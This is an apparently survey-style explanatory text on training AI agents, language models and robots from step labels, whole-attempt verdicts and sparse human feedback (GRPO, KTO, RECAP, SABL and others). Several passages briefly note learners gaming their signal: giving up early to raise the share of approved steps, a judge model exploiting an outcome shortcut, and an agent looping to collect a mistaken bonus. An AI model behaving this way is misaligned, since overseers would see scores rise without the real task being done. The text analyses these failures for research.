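An agent that uses software tools can do harm that a wrong step in a mathematical solution can't, such as deleting a file or sending an email to the wrong person. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected step labels for this kind of work in *AgentProcessBench*. The 200 tasks involved answering questions from several documents, researching on the web, calling software functions or serving customers. Five language models attempted each task, and experts labelled all 8,509 steps in the 1,000 attempts.

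A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 label mainly allows for exploration. If an agent opens a valid web address and the page turns out to be missing, the step gets 0, because the agent could not have known that beforehand. Repeating a failed action unchanged gets −1.

#### What to do after a mistake

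Suppose an agent misreads a birth year, correctly calculates an age from it, and later searches again and finds the right year. The raters of PRM800K's second phase would have stopped labelling at the misreading. In AgentProcessBench, an error carries over to every later step that depends on it, so the calculation also gets −1. Later steps can get positive labels again once the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

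*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) labels every step separately, because an agent that searches for evidence can recover from a bad query with a better one. A language model rates each step, checking both its logic and whether the retrieved documents support it. Under this rule, the calculation's label depends on whether the rater marks it down for the unsupported year. A process reward model will learn whichever choice its raters make, so designers need to settle the rule before they collect labels.

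#### How well the experts agreed

Two experts labelled each attempt in AgentProcessBench. They gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. These figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 53 per cent of steps by chance alone.

The experts could see official solutions and labels from three language models. To check whether the models' labels had influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 attempts without those labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06 per cent of steps. With the same level of chance agreement, that would be a kappa of about 0.66. The researchers conclude that the models' labels mostly made the task easier and did not introduce much bias. But the drop in agreement suggests that some of the original agreement came from seeing the same hints. The rule about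 later steps probably raised agreement too, since two experts who spot the same error will give the same label to every step that follows from it.

#### Good steps in failed attempts

The labels also show how much a single judgement of a whole attempt can miss about its individual steps. In the function-calling tasks, 64 per cent of the steps in failed attempts were correct and useful. In the document questions, 14 per cent of the steps in successful attempts were wrong.

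Counting good steps can also mislead. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so made fewer mistakes. A model rewarded for its share of approved steps might also learn to give up early.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the steps. The best model matched the experts' labels on 81.6 per cent of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported none, in 65.8 per cent of attempts. The two models whose errors they examined closely gave +1 too readily and were least accurate on neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

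### How far along is the robot?

Robot tasks have no natural division into lines or tool calls. Progress models for robots therefore usually estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete, or whether the robot has moved forwards or backwards between two images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers obtain training labels for these models and sorts the methods by how much people contribute.

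Some researchers still have people score progress directly, mark the moment of success or draw a curve of progress over time. People can recognise things that are hard to compute, such as whether a grip is secure, but labelling every image is slow. Many projects therefore ask them to mark only a few key images or the boundaries between stages, and a program fills in the values between them. Others have a model propose labels for people to correct, or ask people only about cases where the model is uncertain. (Dividing a task into a checklist of subgoals can also make raters more consistent.)

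One approach uses no human labels, only recordings of successful attempts. It uses elapsed time to measure progress, assuming that later images show the task closer to completion. On the grid, a robot that takes the eight-move detour would get an eighth of the total progress for its first step left, even though that step lengthens the remaining route from six moves to seven. A robot would also get credit for waiting. To provide examples of failure, some researchers play successful recordings backwards or pair them with the wrong instruction. People usually still have to make the recordings, often by steering the robot.

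Hand-made labels remain important for testing these models. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected 24 tasks in which a single image doesn't show how far the robot has got, such as pressing the same button eight times. They marked 552 stages by hand in 120 recordings, or about one for every 130 images. On a scale from 0 to 100, five existing progress models were off by 15.6 to 31.0 points on average, although some had access to the whole history.

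When the researchers told the models which stage the robot was in and placed each estimate within that stage, the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. Much of this improvement comes from the hint itself. A stage covers about 22 points on average, so always guessing its midpoint would be wrong by only about 5 points if progress within it were steady. When each estimate instead started from where the model's previous one had ended, the errors were between 4.7 and 17.1 points. The models mostly lacked a record of what the robot had already done. The researchers then had general-purpose vision-language models identify the current stage, which reduced one progress model's error by 63 per cent without human help.

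### Step labels without people

In mathematics, the oldest substitute for human labels is *Monte Carlo* labelling, in which a model finishes the solution many times from each step, as in the measurement of progress above. Many versions approve a step if at least one completion reaches the right answer. They would approve the wrong step 5x = 6x − 7 in the example, because 5 of the 100 completions still succeeded. Labelling a ten-step solution with 16 completions per step requires generating 160 completions.

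A stronger model can also act as the rater. Zeng and colleagues had one label 84,098 solutions to questions in 14 subjects, from law to biology, because process reward models trained only on mathematics helped little in other subjects. They checked 90 of the solutions by hand and estimated that about 75 per cent had correct labels. The labels' accuracy depended heavily on giving the model definitions of good and bad steps and the correct final answer. Without them, its agreement with the researchers fell from 83 to 7 per cent on solutions it had originally judged entirely correct.

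Kim and colleagues showed that such labels can improve an agent. Their process reward model helped to choose pairs of better and worse search steps, and the agent learned from these pairs. Across five tests, the agent answered an average of 34.5 per cent of questions exactly right, compared with 32.7 per cent when the pairs depended only on final answers. Judging only by final answers rewards an agent that finds the wrong document but happens to answer correctly.

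#### Learning to find errors from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to judge steps without giving it any step labels. Their method, TIPS, works as follows:

1. The model reads a solution and writes out its reasoning about it.
2. It labels each step right or wrong, then predicts whether the solution as a whole is correct.
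3. It gets a reward of 1 if that last prediction is right and 0 otherwise.
4. Training compares several responses to the same solution and reinforces everything in the more successful ones, including the reasoning and the step labels.

Checking the steps carefully should make the final prediction more accurate, so training indirectly rewards careful checking. The model's score for finding errors rose by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave just the labels.

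The researchers also prove a lower limit on how much information the reasoning contains about the steps. This limit equals the model's uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus the uncertainty due to wrong predictions, minus the uncertainty that would remain given which steps were correct. If half of all solutions are correct and the model initially has no information about which, its uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Predictions that are wrong 10 per cent of the time subtract 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the correctness of the steps leaves almost no uncertainty about the outcome, so the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits about the steps. If the steps left 0.5 bits of uncertainty, as they might in an agent's task, the limit would fall to 0.03 bits.

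The proof does not guarantee that the model identifies the right step, because knowing that a solution is wrong already reveals something about its steps. One model in the experiments did find such a shortcut, and its predictions of the outcome kept improving while its ability to locate errors peaked and then declined. On AgentProcessBench, TIPS raised the rates at which three models correctly found the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

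#### Counting the work that remains

*DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gets labels for agents from recorded attempts. At each point in a successful attempt, it counts the tokens (words or parts of words) the agent had left to write. A second model learns to predict this number, and a step counts as progress if the prediction falls. During training, the outcome still decides whether an attempt is reinforced or discouraged. The predictions only shift credit towards steps that made progress, or blame towards steps that moved the agent further from finishing.

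Agents trained this way scored on average 5.7 and 7.2 points higher than agents that received equal credit for every step, although each result comes from a single training run. The predictions agreed with AgentProcessBench's experts on only 56.9 per cent of good and bad steps, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Such rough labels may still be useful because a wrong label can only misplace credit within an attempt, and cannot make a failed attempt count as a success.

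### Cost and accuracy

*ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), can be used to compare these sources of labels in mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions, and in each a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. The table shows results reported with TIPS. Math-Shepherd and SCAN use Monte Carlo labels, and ImplicitPRM is an earlier method that learns from outcomes.

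| Source of labels | Model trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo with errors filtered out (SCAN) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 |
| 197,000 outcomes (ImplicitPRM) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.5 |
| 3,200 outcomes (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.7 |
| 3,200 outcomes (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 |
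| No training, only instructions | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 |

In the first two rows, which use the same base model, human labels gave almost twice the score of Monte Carlo labels, though the training problems differed. The newer Qwen3 models could already find errors fairly well when simply asked. Training with SCAN or ImplicitPRM made Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse at this, while TIPS improved its score by about 14 points using a few thousand outcomes that a program could check.

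The comparison did not include a Qwen3 model trained on human step labels, so it can't show whether such labels would still help. For mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the case for paying people to label every step of the training data is now weak. The case is stronger for agents and robots, where success depends less directly on each step. In all three areas, researchers still use human step labels to test whether the cheaper methods work.

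## Learning from one verdict on a whole attempt

Step labels show a learner where it went wrong, but often there is only a verdict on the result. For example, a user presses thumbs-down under a reply, a program finds that the final answer to a math problem is wrong, or an operator notes that a robot failed to fold a shirt. The learner has to work out which of its actions to repeat from many such verdicts.

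### Making successes more likely

Let r be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let p be the chance that the current policy gets a yes. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust θ, the numbers that define the policy, in the direction that raises p fastest. That direction is an average over attempts:

∇p = average of r ∇log π(attempt)

Here π(attempt) is the probability that the policy produces the whole attempt. As in COACH, ∇log π is the direction in which to change θ to make something more likely, in this case the attempt. The learner can estimate the average from a few attempts, without knowing why any of them succeeded. REINFORCE is the classic algorithm for doing this.

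The verdict applies equally to every action in the attempt. If the robot on the grid steps left, steps back and then takes the shortest route to the charger, a yes makes all eight moves more likely, including the two wasted ones. Wasted moves also occur in failed attempts, so the effects of the verdicts on them partly cancel out over many attempts, but a label on each step would identify them at once.

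REINFORCE is also noisy. If the policy already succeeds nine times in ten, nearly every attempt pushes the policy towards repeating it, and these pushes mostly cancel out. Learners therefore subtract a *baseline* b, such as the usual success rate, and weight each attempt by r − b instead of r. This doesn't change the average direction, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so giving every attempt the same extra weight has no effect on average. Subtracting b does reduce the noise. With a success rate of 90 per cent, the average squared weight falls from 0.9 without a baseline to 0.09 with b = 0.9.

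### Eight attempts, two successes

The right baseline differs between tasks, since success is more surprising on a hard problem than on an easy one. *Group-relative* methods estimate the baseline by having the learner attempt the same task several times. The best known is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It subtracts the group's average verdict from each verdict, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the verdicts vary.

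Suppose a language model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average verdict is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The table compares these weights with those of two other methods described in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025).

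| Method | Baseline | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | Average of the other seven attempts | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | Average of all eight, then rescaled | 1.73 | −0.58 |

If all eight attempts succeed, the average is 1, and every attempt gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, the average is 0, and every weight is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases, the eight attempts leave the policy unchanged, because the verdicts don't show that any attempt was better than another.

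*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update always points from the failures towards the successes and that its size is proportional to the group's standard deviation.

| Successes out of 8 | Each success | Each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
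| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO gives the largest weight to a success that is the only one in its group. If the model guessed the answer or made two errors that cancelled out, GRPO strongly reinforces the faulty reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examines this problem.

#### How often a group teaches nothing

If a learner succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same verdict with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this probability is 10 per cent when the learner succeeds a quarter of the time, but 92 per cent when it succeeds 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a training run in which 85 per cent of groups gave no signal at the worst point.

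*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a beneficial natural curriculum in which the learner concentrates on tasks it can sometimes do. But the learner still has to make the attempts that teach it nothing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that performance was lower at points in training where more problems had no successful attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation doesn't show how much the wasted attempts hurt performance, because a weaker model would also fail more problems completely.

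Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which tasks matter most. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO still aims to raise the chance of success on each task, but how much a gain counts depends on how high that chance already is. With very large groups, a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much on a task the learner solves 1 per cent of the time as on one it solves half the time. With groups of eight, it counts only about 1.4 times as much, because most groups on the harder task contain no success.

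*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one remedy, used in a method called DAPO, which is to discard groups whose attempts all got the same verdict and sample new ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every success a weight of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. If all eight attempts fail, the learner then makes all eight less likely, which on average raises the chance that a later group contains a success. But fixed weights add noise. For a learner that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the average squared weight is about 25 times as large with a baseline fixed halfway between yes and no as with a baseline equal to the true success rate.

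#### A critic instead of a group

Repeating each task many times can be slow or expensive. Actor-critic methods instead train a critic to predict the outcome from the current state, and use its predictions as the baseline. The widely used algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) works this way.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used PPO to train agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged whether the agent had completed the task, using only the instruction and the final screenshot. Training on these verdicts raised success rates on three benchmarks by about 7.5 percentage points on average. When the researchers also corrected for how often the verdicts were wrong, the average gain was 12.6 points, and success on Linux tasks rose from 28.3 to 43.2 per cent.

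### KTO: learning from unpaired answers

Group-relative methods need several new answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot user usually judges one answer to a prompt that nobody else has sent. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from a stored collection of such answers, each marked "desirable" or "undesirable".

KTO doesn't train a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a *reference model*, usually a copy from before this training, and treats the change in an answer's probability as its *implicit reward*:

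r = ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

If the model has become three times as likely to give an answer, the implicit reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Long answers can have much larger rewards. Making each word of a 100-word answer about 16 per cent more likely gives a reward of about 15.

KTO then compares this reward with a *reference point*, z₀, which is the average implicit reward of the answers that the model would currently give. This average is also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The loss that training tries to reduce is:

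- for a desirable answer, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for an undesirable answer, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off as the reward moves away from z₀, and the weights λ_D and λ_U are normally both 1. If z₀ is 5 and an answer's reward is 15, then σ(0.1 × (15 − 5)) is about 0.73. The loss is about 0.27 if the answer is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable. Training reduces the loss by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

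The reference point, z₀, works much like a baseline. If the model crudely makes all kinds of answers to a prompt more likely, for example by adopting a style that good and bad answers share, z₀ also rises and the desirable answers gain little. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Generating new answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and set negative estimates to zero.

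KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their experiments with money, losses typically counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains. KTO's default settings weight gains and losses equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles. Prospect theory inspired the shape of KTO's loss function, but it is not evidence that the function matches how raters judge answers.

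#### When one answer is much rarer

If people mark ten answers undesirable for every desirable one, the undesirable ones would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of desirable answers) / (λ_U × number of undesirable answers)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable answers, λ_U could stay at 1 while λ_D rises to between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as in preventing toxic language.

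They tested this by removing 90 per cent of the desirable answers from a training set and setting λ_D to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data still did better than one trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO) on the full set of pairs.

#### Against training on pairs

DPO uses the same implicit reward but needs two answers to each prompt and a rater's choice between them. It trains the model to give the preferred answer the higher reward. To compare the methods, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable answer for KTO. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter model after one pass through the data.

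| Test | Before either method | DPO | KTO, both answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO clearly led in mathematics and mixed reasoning, even with half the answers. On open-ended requests, where GPT-4 judged the replies, the results depended on the model. Without earlier training on example answers, KTO did significantly better than DPO on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

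In another test, KTO with one answer per prompt used 72 per cent less data than DPO. GPT-4 preferred KTO's replies over the reference answers 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the test shows that KTO performed about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it was better.

These experiments don't show how KTO handles real yes-or-no judgements, because the labels came from comparisons between two answers. A rater asked about each answer separately might have approved both or neither.

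#### When KTO does worse

KTO learns most from answers whose reward is close to the reference point. With β = 0.1, an answer 50 units away has less than 3 per cent of the maximum influence. This helps when an answer is mislabelled, because training doesn't keep pushing the model to fit it. But a correct example that is hard to learn may also have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better than KTO when preference data contains few errors or contradictions. They suggest using a smaller β and more passes through the data to help KTO learn hard examples.

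The results also depend on the weights. When the researchers lowered λ_D to 0.5 on balanced data, the mixed-reasoning score fell from 52.6 to 30.5, well below DPO's. Even at 1.33, which is within their recommended range, the score fell to 45.4.

One of their theoretical arguments for KTO is weaker than it looks. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A relative to B by about 58, so it still favours B if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B. A KTO update also makes A more likely relative to B. The proof compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update, so it doesn't establish that KTO's final policy would favour A.

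#### A classifier and other variants

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents BCO, a method that trains the language model as a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the implicit reward. This resembles the yes-or-no reward model P(yes) = exp(R) / (exp(R) + 1), except that the language model itself supplies R.

BCO's loss is never smaller than DPO's for the same answers. If a is the scaled reward of a good answer and b that of a bad one, DPO's loss is ln(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ). BCO's loss for the two answers is ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + ln(1 + eᵇ), which equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ + eᵇ + eᵇ⁻ᵃ). The extra terms are always positive, so lowering BCO's loss also limits DPO's loss, without requiring paired answers.

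BCO also adjusts for differences between the prompts that receive each judgement. Users might press thumbs-down mostly on programming questions and thumbs-up mostly on requests for recipes, so training could favour certain topics instead of better answers. On data with such differences, BCO performed best with two base models and three datasets. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's cut its mathematics score from 53.5 to 42.5. Their data had a good and a bad answer to every prompt, so BCO's adjustment would have had no mismatch between prompts to correct.

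Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, extended KTO to models that refine all the words of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Calculating the exact probability of an answer is impractical for these models, so the researchers used an estimate of a lower bound. Their reference point was the average reward of the answers in the current batch, which resembles the group average in GRPO except that the answers are to different prompts. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9 per cent of cases on one dataset and 62.3 per cent on another. Unpaired judgements therefore helped, but these figures don't show whether pairs would have helped more.

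### From a robot's success to a judgement on every action

A robot that makes coffee may send thousands of commands to its motors before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *π∗0.6* (2025), an article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that struggled to fit a portafilter (the handled coffee holder) into an espresso machine. The mistake was in how the robot had picked up the portafilter earlier, which a "no" at the end of the attempt doesn't reveal.

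In the accompanying paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which turns verdicts on whole attempts into a yes or no for every action. It works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An expert can also take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
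2. A value model learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty, so situations that tend to lead to failure get a low value.
3. The change in predicted value gives an estimate of each action's advantage.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold, the program labels the action "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
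5. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with these labels as an extra input. When the robot later works on its own, its input always says "positive".

RECAP estimates an action's advantage by comparing the value model's predictions before the action and 50 steps later. Suppose the model predicts 400 remaining steps before the action and 330 afterwards. The robot has moved 70 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If a bad grip instead raises the prediction to 500, the advantage is 400 − 500 − 50 = −150. The grip can therefore get a negative advantage even though the failure comes later.

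The resulting label means roughly "better than usual", as a yes does in COACH, but the threshold can make the standard stricter or looser. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10 per cent.

The grid shows why imitating positively labelled actions can improve a policy. Suppose half of the robot's recorded attempts begin with up and half with left, and 80 per cent of the ups but 20 per cent of the lefts have positive labels. Then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80 per cent, of the positive examples are ups. A policy that imitates those examples goes up 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. This method needs no policy gradient, which is hard to calculate for the kind of model that controls these robots, and it lets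 the robot keep learning from old attempts.

#### Coffee, boxes and laundry

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that had already learned from demonstrations. After further training on its own attempts and experts' corrections, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso or folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

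Most of these results combine verdicts with corrections, and RECAP labels every correction positive, assuming that experts correct well. The T-shirt and shorts task gives better evidence for verdicts alone, because the robot received no corrections. Over two rounds of 300 attempts each, the number of items it folded per hour rose by 50 per cent. On the same task, RECAP also did much better than PPO and another established method trained on the same data. The 2026 version of *π∗0.6* adds a test without the robot's own attempts, in which performance fell.

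They also tried to remove one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to autonomous practice alone, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists more than 600 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the verdicts contributed.

RECAP still needs people to label attempts and reset the scene. People judge only whether an attempt succeeded, and the robot learns to be fast because the researchers added a penalty for every step. The value model reflects what usually happened next in the recorded data, which comes from both human control and earlier policies. If those policies nearly always dropped a cup after gripping it by the rim, the model will label that grip negative, even if the robot has since learned to hold on.

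## Learning when judgements are rare

RECAP needs a person to label every attempt, but learners often practise for hours with nobody watching, and even an attentive rater leaves many actions unjudged. A judgement that comes a fraction of a second late is a smaller problem, since COACH credits it to an earlier action. When judgements are missing, the learner has to learn more from each one it gets, or use them for something that requires fewer.

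### What silence means

TAMER and COACH learn nothing when the rater stays silent. This wastes information if the rater had a reason for not answering. For example, if a dog trainer gives treats but never scolds, the dog can infer from a withheld treat that it did something wrong.

In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which learns from silence as well as from answers. It assumes that the rater first decides whether an action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The rater then either answers or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ if the action seemed right and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong, so:

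P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a rater makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and mostly praises, staying silent after 10 per cent of the moves that seem right and 90 per cent of those that seem wrong. Silence then follows a right move with probability 0.18 and a wrong one with probability 0.82. The robot on the grid goes left from the start, and the rater says nothing. If exactly one direction is right and all four were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

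| Direction | Probability before | Chance of silence if this direction is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| Up, right and down (each) | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.31 |

An explicit no would have lowered the probability for "left" to 0.04, so silence from this rater is nearly as informative as a no. If the rater mostly punished, with μ⁺ at 0.9 and μ⁻ at 0.1, silence would raise the probability to 0.60. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, silence would not change the probability. An explicit answer has the same effect in all three cases, because a yes is always nine times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one.

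A learner rarely knows a rater's habits in advance. An extension called I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates them from situations where explicit answers have already shown which action is right. There, the learner can check how often the rater stayed silent after right and wrong actions. I-SABL alternates between estimating these habits and choosing the action with the highest score in each situation:

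score = α × (yeses − noes) + β × silences

If the learner were given the habits of the rater who mostly praises, α would be ln 9, or 2.20, and β would be ln(0.18/0.82), or −1.52, so each silence would count as about 0.7 of a no.

#### Dogs, rats and a corn field

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online. People used a keyboard to reward or punish an animated dog, which had to run towards rats approaching a corn field from 12 points. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 training sessions by when people responded. In 125 sessions, they usually responded to correct actions but not to wrong ones, and in 93 they usually responded to both. In six sessions they mostly punished, and in three they seldom responded.

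In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that treated judgements as numerical rewards. This is not evidence for learning from silence, however, because SABL ignores silence when μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, as they were in this study.

The second study, which compared SABL with I-SABL, is a better test. Twenty-six people from dog-training forums finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two learned at about the same speed until the dog knew three-quarters of the right responses, which would make sense if I-SABL first needs some explicit answers to infer the rater's habits.

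Both algorithms assume that, apart from mistakes, a rater approves only the best action. He, Chen and An (2020) object in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that raters may not know which action is best. In poker, for instance, a poor choice sometimes wins the hand. Raters may then approve anything close to the best action and stay silent when they are unsure.

In He and colleagues' model, the chance of a yes falls along a bell curve as an action gets further from the rater's favourite. If the curve has a standard deviation of one position, an action one position away gets a yes 61 per cent as often as the favourite, and an action two positions away 14 per cent as often. The learner estimates the curve's width from the rater's answers. This method outperformed I-SABL in experiments that included 40 people training a virtual dog. The task suited the model, because the dog's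 chance of catching a rat fell along a similar curve.

Silence can also mean approval. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, treating silence as a yes improved learning. A fixed rule for interpreting silence is therefore risky when the learner has no data yet on how a particular rater behaves.

### A model that judges the rest

A reward model can judge behaviour that no person has seen, but it also gives an answer for situations unlike any in its training data. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, dealt with this by using only the predictions in which the model was confident. FRESH (Feedback-based Reward Shaping) works as follows:

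1. A person watches recordings of the learner playing a game and marks actions and states as good or bad, skipping any that are unclear.
2. Ten small networks, built on top of a shared one, learn to predict the best action in each state. Another ten learn to predict whether a state is good. Each trains on a different random sample of the judgements.
3. The program averages the ten predictions and discards the result if they differ too much.
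4. The learner gets a bonus of 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good, in addition to the game's own reward.

The researchers chose two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, in which points arrive long after the actions that earned them. They began with 500 judgements for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and collected more during training. In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21 per cent more than a human expert, while the best algorithm without human feedback scored 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH matched the expert. Deep TAMER, which learns from human judgements alone, had already reached about 180 in Bowling, so the judgements probably account for most of FRESH's improvement in that game.

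Generalising also spreads mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts approval for one position, it may do the same for every similar position, and the learner can collect the bonus each time it returns. Early in training, when the judgements covered few situations, such bonuses could distract the learner from the game and trap it in a cycle. Xiao and colleagues countered this with a penalty whenever the screen barely changed. They suggest that rewarding changes in potential instead would solve the problem more generally.

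The confidence check prevented some of the damage. With one network of each kind instead of ten, the average Bowling score fell below the expert's and the results became less stable. Discarding too many or too few predictions also lowered scores. But the check can detect a mistake only if the networks disagree about it. If a rater approves the same bad move every time, all ten are likely to learn to approve it.

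### Choosing what to ask

Judging a learner's ordinary behaviour often adds little to earlier judgements, so *active learning* algorithms choose which cases to show the rater. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves an upper limit on how many questions such an algorithm needs when the answers are yes or no and sometimes wrong.

Their learner first explores without any reward and records the states and actions it encounters. It then considers a set of rules the rater might be using to tell good actions from bad. To choose each question, it compares pairs of rules that nearly agree on the questions already selected, and picks the recorded action on which two such rules differ most. It selects all its questions before receiving any answers, so the rater can answer them in one sitting. Finally, it fits a rule to the answers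 and plans a policy that collects as many predicted yeses as possible.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

H × d² / Δ²

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, and d measures how complex the possible rules are. If each rule is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. Δ is the margin by which the rater beats guessing, so a rater who is right at least 80 per cent of the time has a Δ of 0.3. At 60 per cent, Δ falls to 0.1 and the limit becomes nine times as high.

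The number of judgements needed does not depend on how close to perfect the policy has to be. Once the learner has the right answer for every state and action, it can improve the policy without more judgements. This still takes more exploration, but that uses the robot's time rather than the rater's.

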